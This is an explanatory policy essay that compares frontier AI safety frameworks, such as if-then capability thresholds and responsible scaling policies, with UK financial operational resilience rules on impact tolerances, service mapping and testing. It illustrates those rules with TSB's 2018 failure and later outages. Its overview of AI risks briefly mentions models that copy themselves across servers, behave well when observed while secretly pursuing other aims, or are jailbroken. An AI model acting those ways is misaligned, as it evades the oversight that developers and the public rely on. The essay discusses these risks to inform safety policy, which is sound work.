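# What Frontier AI Safety Frameworks Could Borrow from Operational Resilience Regulation

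## What are frontier AI safety frameworks and operational resilience rules?

A frontier AI safety framework is a policy in which a developer of the most capable AI models explains how it will assess and reduce the severe risks from those models. Operational resilience rules are financial regulations that require banks, insurers and payment systems to keep their most important services going through a serious disruption, or to restore them before the damage becomes intolerable. The UK's rules took effect in 2022, and the first AI framework appeared in 2023. The two developed separately. AI developers mostly ask whether a model has become dangerous enough to need stronger protection, while financial regulators assume that something will fail and ask how bad the consequences can get.

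### What safety frameworks are for

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose models. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is an archived copy of promises that sixteen companies made at the summit. Those companies accepted a definition of frontier AI as highly capable models or systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced ones. The models that meet this definition change as the technology advances.

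Frontier AI safety frameworks focus on extreme harms. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) limited its commitments to catastrophic risks, meaning devastation on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The policy covered only devastation that a model directly caused and that would not have happened without it. Anthropic left misinformation, bias and privacy to other parts of its work.

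Harm on that scale can arise in two ways. The first is misuse, where a person sets out to do damage and a model makes it easier, for example by giving expert advice on a biological weapon or carrying out much of a cyberattack. The second doesn't require a malicious person. A model that can act on its own for long periods might behave in ways its designers and operators never intended, because the methods for steering such systems are imperfect.

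Companies' frameworks differ in which risks they cover. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve published frameworks in the December 2025 edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). The most common concerns were biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, which could speed up the development of more capable models. Some companies also cover models that could copy themselves across servers and support themselves financially, or that could behave well when observed while secretly pursuing other aims. A few frameworks, such as those of Cohere and NVIDIA, focus more on risks in particular fields of use than on catastrophic risks.

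Most of these frameworks share a conditional form. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, described it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has capability X, the developer must have protections Y in place. If Y is not ready, the developer delays the model's release or further development until it is. X is a capability threshold, a specified level of ability at which the developer's obligations change. Y consists of safeguards, meaning any measures that make harm from a model less likely or smaller.

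Karnofsky's example concerns weapons. Suppose X is the ability to advise a malicious person so well that he or she would have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. Y then has two parts:

- The developer may release the model only in ways that reliably defeat a determined person who tries to extract such advice.
- The developer must store the model so securely that a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who holds the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests.

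A developer that cannot manage both should not release the model or even keep it. If a model does not reach X, its developer has no such duty but must keep testing.

Part of the appeal is political. People who think dangerous abilities are imminent can sign up to a conditional promise, and so can people who think those abilities will never arrive, because they expect the condition to stay unmet and the promise to require little of them. The promise then depends on tests of whether a model has met the condition. Nobody can run the decisive test, which would be to ask novices to build and release a weapon, so developers use easier substitutes, which they call evaluations, and infer from the results how close a model is to the threshold.

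### The UK regulators and two kinds of resilience

Three bodies wrote the UK's operational resilience rules. The Bank of England, the country's central bank, is responsible for the stability of the financial system as a whole. It also directly supervises financial market infrastructures, which are the payment systems and clearing houses that other firms' transactions pass through. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is part of the Bank, supervises around 1,292 banks, building societies, credit unions, insurers and major investment firms, mainly to keep them safe and sound. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) is a separate regulator responsible for consumer protection, fair and orderly markets, and competition.

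The division of labor matters because one breakdown can do several kinds of damage. *Building the UK financial sector's operational resilience* (Bank of England, 2018), a joint discussion paper from the three authorities, explains that customers who cannot access their savings are harmed well before the bank's survival is in doubt, so the FCA may step in earlier than the PRA. The paper also notes that a firm might regard a disruption as a manageable risk when its regulators do not. They can disagree because a firm counts its own losses, while much of the damage may fall on other people.

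For most of the period after the 2008 financial crisis, regulators concentrated on financial resilience, the ability to absorb losses without collapsing. The main tool is capital, which is money from shareholders and retained profits that absorbs a bank's losses before its depositors and other creditors lose anything. *Resilient banking sector*, a statement from the banks' trade body UK Finance, reports that by the time of the discussion paper, banks held about three times as much capital on average as before the crisis.

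Regulators at first treated operational problems the same way. *Operational resilience in a macroprudential framework* (Adeney, Hitchins and colleagues, 2024), a Bank of England staff paper, traces the history to the banking failures of the mid-1990s, notably at Barings and Daiwa. Those cases showed that breakdowns in a bank's own processes could cause enormous losses, and international standard-setters responded by requiring banks to hold capital against that risk too. This capital covers losses but does not restore a failed payment system, so a solvent bank can still leave its customers unable to pay their rent.

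The Prudential Regulation Authority defines operational resilience as the ability to prevent, adapt to, respond to, recover from and learn from operational disruptions. These disruptions can have any cause, such as a cyberattack, a botched software upgrade, a supplier's failure or a flood. In the discussion paper, the UK financial authorities called operational resilience "no less important than financial resilience."

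A handful of terms carry the regime:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Important business service | A service to outside users whose disruption could threaten the firm, its customers or the financial system |
| Impact tolerance | The maximum tolerable disruption to an important business service, always including a time limit |
| Mapping | Documenting the people, processes, technology, facilities and information that a service depends on |
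| Severe but plausible scenario | A serious disruption, short of the most extreme, in which the firm must be able to stay within its impact tolerances |

The rules focus on services, and the resources behind a service matter only as far as the service needs them. Making payments can count as an important business service, but running the firm's payroll cannot, because nobody outside the firm uses it. The PRA suggests that a firm set its tolerance by imagining the service unavailable for a certain time, judging the effects, and then imagining longer outages until it finds the point at which the harm becomes unacceptable. If five days without the service would endanger the country's financial stability, the firm has to set its tolerance at less than five days.

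The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the whole system, accepted in 2018 that firms could not meet its tolerances in the most extreme circumstances, and that trying to would make financial services inefficient. The regulators therefore ask firms to stay within tolerances only in "severe but plausible" scenarios.

### Where the two traditions began

The UK approach dates from the discussion paper of July 2018. Its central argument was that firms should plan on the assumption that disruptions will occur, because they cannot prevent every risk from materializing and often discover what a service depends on only after something has gone wrong. In the news release, the Bank of England's *Discussion paper* (2018), the authorities asked firms to do this "as well as seeking to prevent" disruption. French (2018), in *Banks asked how prepared they are for TSB-style meltdown*,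 reported that the work was not a direct result of TSB's troubles that spring, when an IT failure locked the bank's customers out of their accounts.

The Financial Services Consumer Panel, which advises the FCA, conceded in its 2018 response, *Building the UK financial sector's operational resilience*, that a "zero failure" regime was unachievable and asked instead for the least possible impact on consumers. In *Operational resilience*, a 2019 speech on the Bank's progress, Strange agreed with a foreign regulator who had described the paper's ideas as a "mindset change."

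Formal proposals followed in December 2019, and the authorities then gave firms more time to respond because of the Covid-19 pandemic. They published final rules on 29 March 2021, which took effect on 31 March 2022 (Bank of England, *Operational Resilience*, 2021). In an accompanying joint paper, the Bank of England's *Operational resilience* (2021), they judged that many firms were still not planning sufficiently for disruptions that would happen.

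Frontier AI safety frameworks are newer than operational resilience rules and began inside companies. Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy on 19 September 2023. The policy drew on a framework from ARC Evals, which later became METR, and borrowed its structure from the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous pathogens, which require stricter containment for more hazardous material. Anthropic's "AI Safety Levels" similarly require stronger security and stricter release conditions for more capable models. The company promised to pause the training of more powerful models, or delay their release, whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to protect them.

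Anthropic acknowledged a weakness in the comparison with pathogens. The highest biosafety levels cover existing organisms that scientists can study, whereas the higher AI levels referred to systems that nobody had built yet. Anthropic therefore defined only the next level in detail and committed to defining each later one before it was needed. It has revised the policy several times since.

Governments took up the idea at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the sixteen companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, China's Zhipu.ai and the United Arab Emirates' Technology Innovation Institute. Each company committed to publish a safety framework, to state at what point severe risks would become intolerable, and not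 to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that point.

These promises were voluntary. METR counted four more signatories by December 2025, and twelve companies with published frameworks. By then California had passed Senate Bill 53, which requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework.

### Preventing a fire and limiting its spread

Fire safety in a building illustrates the contrast. An inspector can check whether a fire could start, for example because the wiring is faulty or someone plans to store fuel in the basement without a proper tank, and keep the building closed until the problem is fixed. A fire engineer instead assumes that a fire has started on the third floor at the busiest hour of the day, and decides how far the flames may spread and how quickly everyone must be out. The engineer then specifies doors, sprinklers and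 stairs to meet those limits, and holds a drill to test whether it all works.

A safety framework resembles an inspector's checklist. When Anthropic (2023) announced its policy, it compared it to the testing that car and aircraft makers do before a product reaches the market. By contrast, the authorities hoped in the 2018 discussion paper that impact tolerances would push boards to plan their response to a breakdown, as well as make breakdowns rarer.

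Safety frameworks and resilience rules both cover prevention and response, but with different emphasis. The PRA's definition of resilience lists prevention first, and Anthropic's first policy already included a maximum time for responding to "jailbreaks," the tricks by which users get a model to break its rules. Still, the two methods leave a company with different things written down. A capability threshold describes a model, usually before any harm has occurred, while an impact tolerance describes how much disruption the firm may allow once something has failed. A developer could therefore keep an if-then commitment to the letter without ever deciding how much harm it would accept from a failed safeguard, or how soon it would have to stop that harm.

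No one appears to have published a proposal to apply the whole financial regime to AI developers. Its core would have to be a counterpart to the impact tolerance. This would be a harm limit, meaning the most harm that one failure may cause before someone stops it. Setting such a limit is part of an assume-failure approach, which takes the failure as given and plans to limit the damage. Banks have an obvious unit for the limit, hours without service, and an outage normally ends when the service is restored. But no one can take back stolen model weights or a released pathogen. For which AI failures could a developer set, test and keep to a harm limit, and would people be safer if safety frameworks contained such limits as well as capability thresholds?

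## How does operational resilience regulation work?

Under the UK regime, every firm chooses its important business services, sets an impact tolerance for each one, maps the resources each service depends on, tests whether it could stay within the tolerances in severe but plausible scenarios, and fixes the weaknesses it finds. Its board then approves a written self-assessment of this work. Firms had until 31 March 2022 to choose their services and set their tolerances, and until 31 March 2025 to make sure they could stay within them.

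Two documents contain most of the detail. The PRA's supervisory statement *SS1/21 Operational resilience* (2021) explains what the PRA's rules require of the firms it supervises. *Building operational resilience* (PS21/3, 2021) contains the FCA's rules and its answers to 73 responses from a public consultation. The FCA's rules also cover payment companies, electronic money companies and investment exchanges.

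### Choosing the services

Firms draw up their own lists of services. The PRA expects each list to be relatively short, and each service on it to deliver a specific outcome to identifiable users. "Mortgages" would be too broad, because it covers a collection of services. The FCA treats online access to a mortgage account as one service and telephone mortgage banking as another. Services need to be this specific so that the firm can set a limit for each one and test it, and so that its board can decide which to fund first.

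Internal functions such as payroll do not qualify, although some firms pointed out that a breakdown there could eventually reach customers. The Bank of England and the other two regulators answered in a joint paper in March 2021 that a longer list could draw attention away from the services that matter most to outsiders. An internal function is still in scope if a service cannot run without it. In the PRA's example of trade execution, if the risk management department has to clear each trade first, the clearance process is part of the service and must be resilient, but the rest of the department need not be.

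The FCA illustrates its rules with three fictional companies, each of which identifies an important business service. An electronic money company has more than eight million retail customers, who can reach their accounts only through a mobile app, and it chooses providing those accounts. An insurance intermediary chooses handling claims. An asset manager chooses generating orders when clients put money into its funds or take it out.

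### Setting a limit before anything fails

The PRA tells firms to set each tolerance by assuming that a disruption will occur and deciding how much impact they could tolerate from that single disruption. They should not consider its cause, probability or likely frequency. Ordinary risk management, by contrast, usually weighs the size of a loss against its likelihood.

Firms must set a tolerance, the point at which an outage has lasted too long, without considering its cause or probability. A customer who cannot pay the rent has the same problem whether a hacker or a flood caused the bank's outage, so the cause makes little difference to how long an outage can acceptably last. If firms could consider probability, one might decide that a ruinous outage was too unlikely to plan for.

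Tolerances don't account for how often disruptions happen, so a firm could suffer a string of outages, each just within its tolerance, and never breach it. When firms asked how to treat several disruptions in quick succession, the FCA told them to keep setting the tolerance for a single disruption, so that it remained an accurate measure of the maximum. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2024) warns that a series of low-level incidents could threaten financial stability if their effects built up.

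The time limit in a tolerance can be a period, such as 24 hours, or a deadline, such as the end of the day. A firm can add a second measure, such as the number of interrupted transactions or the minimum acceptable share of normal capacity. Firms must stay within the limit at the busiest times as well as normal ones. Some respondents wanted to choose their own measures, such as cost or the number of customers affected, and others worried that firms would treat a compulsory time limit as a compliance exercise. The FCA kept the time limit because it makes firms plan for threats that leave little time to react and gives everyone a common standard for comparing firms.

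The FCA's invented companies set very different tolerances for disruption. The electronic money company sets its tolerance at two hours because many users may have no other way to pay their bills. The insurance intermediary allows two days for motor claims, since customers who have had an accident will soon want a courtesy car.

The asset manager cannot settle on one overall tolerance. A fault in its order system could send a wrong or late order to the market, and the loss would depend partly on how volatile the market was. The company therefore cites its existing limit of £30 million in payouts for trading errors. The FCA does not explain how a sum of money would satisfy its own rule on time. The example suggests that time measures harm well when a service stops, but less well when it keeps running and makes errors.

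Respondents also told the Bank of England and its fellow regulators that the failure of several services at once was more likely to threaten the public interest than the failure of one. The regulators kept a separate tolerance for each service, but added that they expected firms to consider which related services might fail at the same time. Customers would be harmed sooner if telephone banking, online banking and access to cash all failed together than if only one did.

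### Whose harm counts

The PRA and the FCA use different tests to set the limit. Under the PRA's rules, a tolerance marks the point where further disruption would endanger the firm's safety and soundness or, for insurers, the protection of policyholders. The largest firms must also consider the stability of the UK's financial system. Under the FCA's rules, a tolerance marks the point where further disruption could cause intolerable harm to any client, or put the financial system or orderly markets at risk. A firm that answers to both regulators may therefore need two tolerances for the same service.

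The PRA works through the case of a custodian, a company that holds securities for other investors. Its clients are small and medium-sized asset managers and investment firms, and it has identified the safekeeping of their securities as an important business service. The custodian makes two judgments:

- After six hours of disruption, clients have trouble settling their trades, which means exchanging the securities and money they owe. This poses a risk of consumer harm.
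- After eight hours, the damage to the custodian's reputation threatens its own safety and soundness.

The FCA's tolerance is therefore six hours and the PRA's is eight. A disruption lasting between six and eight hours would put the clients at risk but not the custodian. The custodian finds weaknesses in its systems and invests enough to stay within six hours, which also meets the PRA's limit.

The PRA accepts this shortcut on some conditions, including that the firm has also tested with the longer limit in mind. The joint paper explains that a short tolerance might narrow the range of events a firm considers. Suppose a cyberattack would take seven hours to clear. A custodian that looked only at its six-hour limit might dismiss the attack as one it could not handle, although recovering in seven hours would still protect the custodian itself.

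Respondents asked the FCA to clarify what "intolerable harm" meant. The FCA declined to define it, arguing that the answer would vary between firms and sectors, and instead listed factors to consider. These include the number of customers affected and how vulnerable they are, the money they could lose, any loss of confidential data, and the chance that the disruption will spread to other firms. The FCA also described intolerable harm as harm from which consumers "cannot easily recover," for example because the firm cannot put a client back in the correct financial position. Ordinary harm and inconvenience are less severe, and the firm should be able to put them right without lasting effects.

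The Lloyd's Market Association (LMA), a trade body for insurers in the Lloyd's of London market, turned this distinction into a three-level scale in *Indicators of Harm and Intolerable Harm*. On this scale, an inconvenience is short-lived and has no adverse financial impact. Harm includes financial losses that the firm can remedy. Intolerable harm includes irreversible losses, physical injury or a risk to life, and businesses having to stop trading because they lack compulsory insurance.

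One respondent to the FCA objected that a limit at the point of intolerable harm comes too late, and that firms should set it earlier so that they can still take preventive measures. The FCA replied that the limit does not stop firms from preventing disruption and that other rules already require them to try. The objection still has some force, because a firm that plans to recover exactly at its limit has no margin for error if it has misjudged when the harm becomes irreparable. The whole method depends on the firm having time between the failure and the limit when it can still repair the harm.

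### Mapping what a service depends on

A company cannot know whether it would meet a two-hour limit until it has mapped what the service needs to run. The map shows weak points, such as a single employee or supplier that everything relies on, and helps the company design test scenarios. Firms asked for templates, but the FCA doubted that even a set of them could reflect each business's specifics.

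In the FCA's illustration, the insurance intermediary's map shows 180 call handlers working from its main office, an online portal in another company's cloud, and contact center technology run by a telecommunications company. The intermediary remains responsible for all of it, so if a supplier fails and the service exceeds its tolerance, the regulators hold the intermediary to account rather than the supplier.

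Mapping can also show that a backup might fail along with the service it is meant to replace. A bank might assume that customers who lose online access will telephone instead. If both services rely on the same system, the bank must not count on one to replace the other in its tests. The FCA reported that firms that had maps before the Covid-19 pandemic were in a much stronger position when it arrived, for example because they could identify their key workers more quickly.

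### Testing how a failure would unfold

The PRA says that resilience tests should focus on response and recovery rather than prevention, because the tolerance already assumes that an incident has happened. Firms can work through a scenario on paper, simulate it, or test their live systems if this carries no material risk of real disruption. Firms that change their operations more often should test more often.

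The FCA lists five kinds of scenario that firms should consider:

- Someone corrupts, deletes or manipulates critical data.
- Facilities or key people become unavailable.
- A critical supplier's services become unavailable.
- Other companies in the market suffer a disruption.
- The technology behind a service fails or runs at reduced capacity.

A firm can make any of these harder by removing more resources or keeping them unavailable for longer. It can also draw on past incidents and near misses, including those in other industries.

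The FCA continued its three illustrations through to the tests:

| Company | Service and limit | What the test revealed | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic money company | Customer accounts, two hours | Gaps in how customers reach the service and in its outside cloud hosting | Added a website as a second route and looked for alternative cloud providers |
| Insurance intermediary | Motor claims, two days | A supplier's foreign subcontractor could not restore the contact center in time, and a backlog of cases built up | Revisited the contract and arranged for extra call handlers after an outage |
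| Asset manager | Generating orders, no single time limit | One wrong order in a volatile market would have caused significant losses | Improved its monitoring of trades and cut the number of trading platforms |

These companies are fictional, so the table shows what the FCA hopes tests will reveal. It doesn't show whether real tests reveal these things or how well the regime has worked in practice.

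Firms also choose how severe their scenarios are. Many asked the regulators to define "severe but plausible," but the regulators refused because they wanted to leave firms flexibility. In their joint paper, the Bank of England and the other regulators argued that firms and regulators should have the same interests here, since a firm that picks easy scenarios might be taking inappropriate risks with its own business.

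This argument is weaker than it looks because, as the same authorities pointed out in 2018, a firm may consider a disruption manageable when its regulators do not. The custodian would have little reason of its own to prepare for a seven-hour outage. The main check is therefore the supervisors, who expect to discuss with each firm how and why it chose its scenarios.

The rules exempt the most extreme events, such as the loss of the power supply or the telecommunications network, which would prevent some firms from delivering their services in time.

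Yet the PRA also wants firms to test scenarios in which they expect to exceed their tolerances. These tests show managers and supervisors the limits of a firm's resilience. The board must judge whether failing in such a scenario is acceptable, and be able to explain its reasoning to supervisors. A firm may not have to recover in time from an extreme event, but it should know in advance that it would fail.

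A firm ignores likelihood when it sets a tolerance, but applying the exemption requires someone to judge likelihood to decide which scenarios are plausible. The PRA only asks firms not to spend too much time on the relative probability of incidents.

### When meeting the deadline would do harm

Under the PRA's approach, a service that keeps running without sufficient integrity, for example because its data are unreliable, is outside its tolerance. A bank could process every payment on time and still be outside its tolerance if an attacker had altered the account balances it used. Firms should therefore test their recovery plans against corrupted data as well as outages.

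Continuing a service can do more damage than suspending it. The PRA gives the example of a firm that cannot be sure of the data behind the service, and the FCA that of a firm that could spread a computer virus by resuming service. Neither regulator wants a firm to restart a dangerous service just to meet its deadline, and the FCA adds that doing so would not count as staying within tolerance. A firm may resume a reduced service if it has checked that this is safe and that customers are better off with it than waiting for a full repair.

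A firm that deliberately stays offline past its impact tolerance must still report this to the FCA. The tolerance is thus mainly a standard for planning and investment. Managers can consider it alongside other information during a crisis, but it does not determine what they should do.

This flexibility could also give a slow or badly prepared firm an excuse. The regulators try to prevent this by asking firms to consider such cases beforehand. The FCA wants firms to include them in their testing plans, and the PRA expects firms setting a tolerance to consider the circumstances in which they might decide not to resume the service in time.

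### Fixing weaknesses and answering for them

When a test shows that a service would exceed its tolerance, the PRA expects the firm to act promptly and set a timetable for repairs. Firms should give priority to the services whose disruption poses the greatest risk, and consider which have the shortest tolerances and which are furthest from meeting them. The PRA is unlikely to accept a complicated business model or operations in several countries as a good reason for falling short, because it regards these as vulnerabilities the firm should address. It is more patient with rapid technological change, since improving resilience may then take time.

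The FCA also requires firms to carry out a "lessons learned" exercise after every scenario test and every real disruption, and then to make the improvements they need to stay within their tolerances. Firms must plan how they would quickly warn and advise customers, including those they cannot contact directly.

The firm records all this in its self-assessment. It lists and justifies each important business service and tolerance, describes its mapping and tests, and names the scenarios in which it could not stay within tolerance. It also sets out its remaining weaknesses and how long it needs to fix them.

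The board must approve and regularly review the services, the tolerances and the self-assessment. Individual members need not be technical experts, but together they must know enough to challenge the managers. If a firm has a chief of operations, that executive should be responsible overall for carrying out the policy and reporting to the board.

The FCA requires firms to keep each version of the document for at least six years and to provide it on request. Firms do not have to publish it, so customers may never learn how long an outage their bank has decided it can tolerate. Frontier AI safety frameworks are more open in this respect because they are published.

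### A limit for the whole payment system

A single bank cannot easily judge how long the country could manage without payments, so the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee sets a tolerance for disruption to the whole financial system. The idea dates from June 2018, when the committee agreed to decide how quickly critical financial companies must restore vital services after a severe but plausible cyber incident (Bank of England, 2023).

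The committee set its first tolerance in March 2021, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Summary and Record* (2023). Under it, the financial system should be able to make payments by the end of the "value date," the day they are due. Because the limit is a deadline rather than a number of hours, a failure in the morning leaves more time for recovery than one in the late afternoon.

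The committee's tolerance concerns firms that must consider financial stability when they apply the resilience rules. According to the Bank of England, these are the banks that the PRA has identified as systemically important, and insurers with more than £15 billion in gross premiums or more than £75 billion in technical provisions (roughly, the money they hold to meet future claims). These firms should take the committee's tolerance into account when they set their own for payments, but it does not automatically replace their judgment.

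In 2022 the Bank of England ran a stress test of a hypothetical data corruption in retail payments. The results, which the Bank summarized the following year, pointed to two situations in which the end-of-day deadline might not work. Rushing to recover could harm financial stability more than missing the deadline, for instance if the data were still corrupt. A firm might also be unable to restore its service until another organization, such as a payment system, had recovered. The committee revised the tolerance in March 2023 to allow for both situations. It also clarified that the tolerance covered all operational disruptions, not only those caused by cyberattacks.

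The committee expects firms in either situation to plan, test and invest so that they can limit the effects on financial stability until the service returns. The Bank of England's *Operational resilience of the financial sector* gives the example of a bank that offers a customer an overdraft so that the customer can keep making purchases when a normal payment has not gone through. The overdraft reduces the harm without restoring the payment service, although the committee regards timely recovery as the best way to limit harm. In July 2026 the committee was still considering whether to set tolerances for vital services other than payments.

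### How the Basel principles and the EU's rules differ

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulators, issued its own principles two days after the UK authorities published their final policy. The Basel Committee (2021) wanted banks to be better able to withstand, adapt to and recover from severe events. The UK authorities helped draft the principles and considered the two approaches aligned on the core ideas, including the assumption that disruptions will occur.

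The definitions differ, however. *Principles for operational resilience*, a summary from the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the committee, defines a bank's tolerance as the disruption it is "willing to accept" in a range of severe but plausible scenarios. A UK firm has to find the point at which disruption would threaten its clients, its own soundness or the financial system, whatever the scenario. The difference matters because a bank might be willing to accept a longer outage than its customers could bear.

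The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers disruptions to information and communication technology, whereas the UK rules cover disruptions of any kind. DORA is also more prescriptive, with detailed requirements for managing technology risks, reporting incidents, testing systems and contracting with technology suppliers. It places the most critical suppliers under direct EU oversight. Firms must set recovery times for their functions and analyze their tolerance for technology disruptions, but DORA, unlike the UK regime, is not built around a separate limit for each important service. The UK may soon add more rules on technology risk. UK Finance (2026) reported in July that the Bank of England and the PRA were preparing a consultation on the subject, at a time when the Financial Policy Committee judged that advances in frontier AI had increased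 the risks to financial stability from cyber and operational weaknesses.

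## Has operational resilience regulation worked in finance?

The rules seem to have left UK financial firms better organized for disruption, but there is little evidence yet that firms can stay within their limits during a severe one. The full duty to do so has applied only since 31 March 2025, and most of the evidence is from before then. Much of it also comes from the regulators who wrote the rules.

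### What went wrong at TSB

TSB, a retail bank with about 5.2 million customers, split from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept using Lloyds's IT systems. Its next owner, the Spanish bank Sabadell, wanted to move TSB to a new version of Sabadell's own platform, which a Sabadell subsidiary would build and run. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2022), the regulator's formal case against the bank, recounts what followed.

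TSB made the move over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018. The data arrived intact, but the platform began to fail almost immediately. Online, mobile and telephone banking broke down, as did technology in all 550 branches. Some card payments also failed, although the underlying payment systems still worked. Worried customers then overwhelmed some of the bank's contact channels, which made matters worse. Williams (2019), in *TSB board 'lacked common sense' in lead-up to IT meltdown*, put the number of people locked out of their accounts at two million. Some of the online faults eased considerably within three days, but according to the Bank of England, TSB did not return to normal business until December. TSB paid customers £32.7 million in redress.

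Poor testing was part of the cause. The new platform ran on two data centers that shared the work so one could carry on if the other failed. TSB had planned to test both running together, but in the last weeks before launch it accepted its supplier's proposal to test only one. The bank's IT department saw this as a technical matter and never raised it with the board. After the launch, errors in how the two centers were set up to work together cut off customers' online sessions. The PRA concluded that TSB had missed a chance to find some of these errors earlier.

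TSB was also badly prepared to recover. The move from Lloyds's systems was largely irreversible. The supplier depended on many subcontractors, and TSB had not rehearsed a failure on this scale with all of them. Yet the bank had already noted that an interruption of more than 24 hours in its main suppliers' services would materially affect the business, which resembled an impact tolerance. The 2021 rules would have required TSB to test whether it could recover in time.

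In December 2022 the FCA fined TSB £29.75 million and the PRA fined it £18.9 million, after a 30% discount for settling. In April 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, then TSB's chief information officer, £81,620. Abarca had run the supplier's Spanish arm before joining TSB. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) faults him for relying too heavily on a letter from the supplier expressing confidence that it was ready. Parts of the letter described work that the supplier and its subcontractors expected to do, not work they had finished. The law firm Slaughter and May, which investigated independently, criticized the whole board, although Williams reported that TSB's chairman disputed some of its findings.

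Regulators imposed all these penalties under older rules on risk management, outsourcing and the conduct of senior managers, because the resilience regime did not yet exist. The TSB case is therefore evidence that the problem was real, but not evidence of whether the new rules solve it. Regulators do not seem to have fined any firm for exceeding an impact tolerance. That is weak evidence about the new rules, because the TSB fines came more than four years after the failure.

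### What the outage figures can show

In early 2025 the Treasury Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, asked nine large banks and building societies how often their systems had failed. Cyprus Mail's *Britain's top banks clocked up 33 days worth of IT glitches* (2025) reported at least 158 incidents between January 2023 and February 2025, lasting at least 803 hours in total, or about five hours each on average.

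The BBC's *Banks to pay customers millions after month's worth of IT outages* pointed out that the total excludes outages at Barclays and Lloyds in early 2025, which both fell on payday for many people. These were two of the most disruptive failures of the period. The Barclays outage lasted three days, according to Computer Weekly's *Big bank systems crashed for over 800 hours in last two years*.

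*Resilience of banking*, from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, reported that the banks most often blamed outside suppliers and planned changes to their own systems. TSB's failure in 2018 involved both.

Comparing recent figures with an older count can't establish that bank outages have become rarer. ITPro's *MPs blast 'unacceptable' rise in online banking failures* reports that the consumer group Which? found 302 incidents at major banks in the last nine months of 2018, or about 34 a month, compared with about six a month in the Committee's more recent data. But the Committee relied on nine banks' reports of failures that kept customers out, and Which? may have counted different banks and smaller faults.

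Even a real fall in incidents would be hard to attribute to the regime. The rules applied to all large UK banks at the same time, so there is no similar group without them for comparison. Banks' technology and the threats to it also changed over those years. Every incident in the Committee's count happened before the March 2025 deadline, while firms were still working toward their tolerances.

Judging these rules by the number of outages has a more basic problem. The rules assume that services will fail, so the test is whether the firm recovered before the harm became intolerable. A five-hour interruption might be well within one service's tolerance and far beyond another's. Firms don't have to publish their tolerances, so MPs and customers usually can't tell which outages exceeded them.

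Several years with few outages would not prove that a bank was ready for a severe failure. The PRA described the Lloyds platform that TSB used before April 2018 as stable and resilient. Few outages on that platform would not have shown how TSB would cope when the replacement platform broke down.

### Two failures at suppliers

Real incidents are a better test than counts because they show how firms respond. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike, a security company, released a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Many financial firms used its product. The FCA's *CrowdStrike outage* reports that the effects on firms varied but consumers suffered minimal harm.

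The FCA credited some of this to its rules. Firms that had mapped their services knew which ones to restore first. Those with detailed maps of their suppliers, and of their suppliers' suppliers, could quickly see where they were exposed. It also helped to have tested scenarios in which several important services failed at once. The weaknesses were mostly in communication and in the links between firms. Some affected firms provided services to other regulated firms, which spread the disruption. Firms' reports to the FCA also varied widely in how prompt and complete they were.

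This is the most direct evidence that the method helps, but it is the regulator's account of its own rules. Well-run firms may also be both more likely to map their services and better at handling a crisis. Luck in which machines crashed might also explain why consumers suffered little harm. The FCA's explanation is still believable because it describes how firms used the maps to decide what to repair first when everything needed attention.

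A later outage showed a limit to what a bank can do alone. In October 2026, a "power event" disrupted Google's London data centers for hours. *Google Cloud outage in UK eases after impacting digital banks*, a Reuters story carried by KSL, reported that the outage affected services at Revolut, a digital bank, including card payments and cash withdrawals. Some HSBC customers also had trouble reaching their accounts. Revolut said that customers' money and data were safe.

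A bank remains responsible for its service when a supplier fails. It can't repair Google's power supply, but it can pay for a second provider or plan another way for customers to make payments. In July 2026 the UK also brought Google Cloud, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle under direct oversight, because a failure at one of them could disrupt many financial firms at once. The Google outage happened only about three months later, so it provides little evidence about whether that oversight works.

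Disruptions continued through the year. PYMNTS's *UK Banking Customers Face Transfer and Payment Glitches* (2026) described problems that customers of several banks and banking apps reported on 27 July. In November the three UK authorities proposed guidance to help firms prepare for and recover from cyberattacks, according to Investment Week's *UK regulators set cyberattack expectations as incidents rise* (2026).

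### What supervisors found after the deadline

The FCA published its review of firms' self-assessments in March 2026, a year after the deadline. The regulator saw good progress across all the requirements. Firms had bought backups that an attacker cannot alter, built standby data centers and tested their suppliers more rigorously, sometimes in joint exercises. The FCA believed that preparing for the rules had made many firms rethink their risks.

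In the same review, the FCA acknowledged that many firms would find it "a complex challenge" to stay within their tolerances in some scenarios, particularly a severe cyberattack or a major supplier outage. Such events are not clearly outside the rules, since the FCA itself cited the 2025 outages at Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Cloudflare, and the cyberattacks on Jaguar, M&S and the Co-op, as severe but plausible events that firms should consider in their tests. So a year after the deadline for firms to be able to stay within their tolerances, their regulator doubted that many of them could do so in some of the cases that matter most. The FCA did not accuse them of breaking the rules, but urged them to fix their own weaknesses and work with the rest of the industry on the harder problems.

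Some of the self-assessments were also unconvincing. The law firm Covington summarized the FCA's complaints in *UK operational resilience rules* (2026):

- Some firms stated that there was no scenario from which they could not recover, without evidence that they had tested this sufficiently. The FCA questioned how their boards could have been confident enough to approve the statement.
- Some maps concentrated on technology and left gaps elsewhere, particularly around suppliers.
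- Some firms had plans for communicating with customers and staff in a crisis but had never tried them out.
- Some reported few or no weaknesses, with too little information for the FCA to judge whether they had looked properly.

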